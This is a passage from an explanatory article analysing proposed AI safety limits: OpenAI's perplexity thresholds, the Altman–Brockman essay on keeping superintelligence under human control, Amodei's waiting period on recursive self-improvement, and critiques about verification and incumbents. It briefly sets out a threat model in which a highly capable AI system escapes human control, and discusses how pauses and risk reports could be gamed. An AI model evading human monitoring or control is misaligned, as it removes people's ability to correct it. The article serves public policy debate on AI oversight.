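| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further major abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Small improvements in prediction have therefore come with large changes in ability. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki doesn't know which abilities will appear in the next range and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. This uncertainty is a reason to stop before reaching that range, but it also means nobody can say which score is dangerous.

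A limit on perplexity would capture some progress that a limit on computing power would miss. A METR researcher who writes as Tenobrus, speaking personally, preferred it because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. But it would miss progress made after pretraining. thezvi points out that the perplexity scores of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models improved enormously by learning to reason. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

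Companies would also have to agree on how to measure perplexity. They use different data and divide text into tokens differently, and Microsoft's AI chief objects that their scores aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki acknowledges most of these weaknesses and wants to combine perplexity with other measures, but he did not set a first limit or a date. The proposal also doesn't specify which milestone would let developers pass the limit or who would verify it, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes.

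Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, broadened the idea in an essay on 30 November. They proposed limiting how much smarter than people AI may become, and said the limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor the models. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

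Shared standards would keep a cautious company from falling behind its competitors, according to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*. But the essay sets no initial limit, names no inspector and specifies no penalty for a company that breaks the agreement, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out. In the two-company example, an agreement without a penalty does not reduce the temptation to cheat.

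### A waiting period for new models

In an essay published a few hours earlier, Amodei asks for a law that, besides providing for risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside companies, would set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. The law would also let the government block training or release when a model passes a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

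As an experiment, Anthropic is adopting a shorter wait of its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt.

The length of the wait limits what evaluators can learn during it. METR's usual evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, so a 14-day wait allows for one evaluation and leaves little time to act on the results. A 90-day wait would be long enough for an investigation like the one METR conducted inside Anthropic, which took 11 weeks, or 77 days. But a wait with a fixed end date can end without reassuring results, unless the agency uses its power to extend it.

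The AI Futures Project used a model to estimate how much each wait would delay two milestones if companies applied it throughout the period of rapid progress. The estimates are medians, and the project says the effect of the longer wait is highly uncertain.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
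| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimate for 60 to 90 days generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The delay would be shorter if companies could decide which upgrades counted as significant.

### Objections that the measures fall short

Lifland calls the waiting period promising but too short. His group's model predicts that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. Amodei calls the same six weeks "very substantial". The six weeks apply to one training run, and Anthropic can keep improving its methods and existing models during that time.

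Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticizes the 14-day wait more harshly. He had compared the race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thought Amodei's first essay proposed slowing to about 50 km/h. After the second essay, he revised that speed to 85 km/h. He assumed six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off, so the 14-day waits would add at most 84 days. Lifland's figure of four weeks is lower because it allows for the work that continues during each wait.

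The underlying disagreement is about how much time is needed. Amodei thinks that with the right choices companies can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, which would also show China that America was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

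Amodei calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes it can be safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be safe. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find out that he was wrong. The promise lacks a trigger as a decision rule, because Amodei names no test result that would change his mind. thezvi would also like him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if everyone took part, since the concern about authoritarian states would then no longer apply.

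### Whether outsiders can verify a pause

Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw its original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The company alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. A commenter on LessWrong suspected that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the following weeks on later stages of training anyway. Even an inspector who confirmed that no pretraining took place in December couldn't rule this out, because a real pause looks the same as an ordinary gap between runs.

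There is some evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors on 26 October, in the document it filed before selling shares. Tech Trenches accepts that a false statement there would carry legal risk, and so believes that Anthropic delayed something. Another commenter expected that a whistleblower would expose the claim if it were false. These arguments make an outright lie less likely, but they don't show how long Anthropic would have waited without the new standard.

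A developer could answer the suspicion by giving an independent evaluator its training schedule, and a written standard for resuming, before it decides on any delay. The evaluator could compare the schedule with what happened and check the evidence for resuming against the standard. The evaluators that both companies have agreed to admit could do this if they had enough access. thezvi reports that the companies aren't giving them everything an employee would see, partly to protect intellectual property. He also doubts that mandatory risk reports would be hard to game.

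The 14-day wait is even harder to check, because an inspector would have to look at what staff used the new model for, not only whether it was running. For example, improving a tool that finds errors in code could help both safety research and development of the next model, and Anthropic decides which of the two the work counts as.

### Whether the rules serve incumbents

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that regulating frontier companies lets those that can afford many lawyers write the rules and shut out everyone else. Freedom Bunker also reports his complaint that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Amodei does propose a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, but that wouldn't help if the established companies had shaped it.

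The strength of the first objection depends on the rule. Audits and risk assessments favour established companies, because newcomers pay about as much for them out of far less revenue. A waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier mostly delays the leader and gives the companies behind it time to catch up. A shared capability limit does the same until those companies reach it. If the leading companies also choose the measure and the milestone for going further, they could pick ones that suit their own methods.

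Critics also suspect that safety announcements are good for business. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI. But they joined a widely followed stock index at the close of trading that day, which forced some funds to buy them, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay. A company can profit from a pause that also reduces risk. To tell whether a pause reduced risk, outsiders would need to know what the company learned during it and what result would have extended it.
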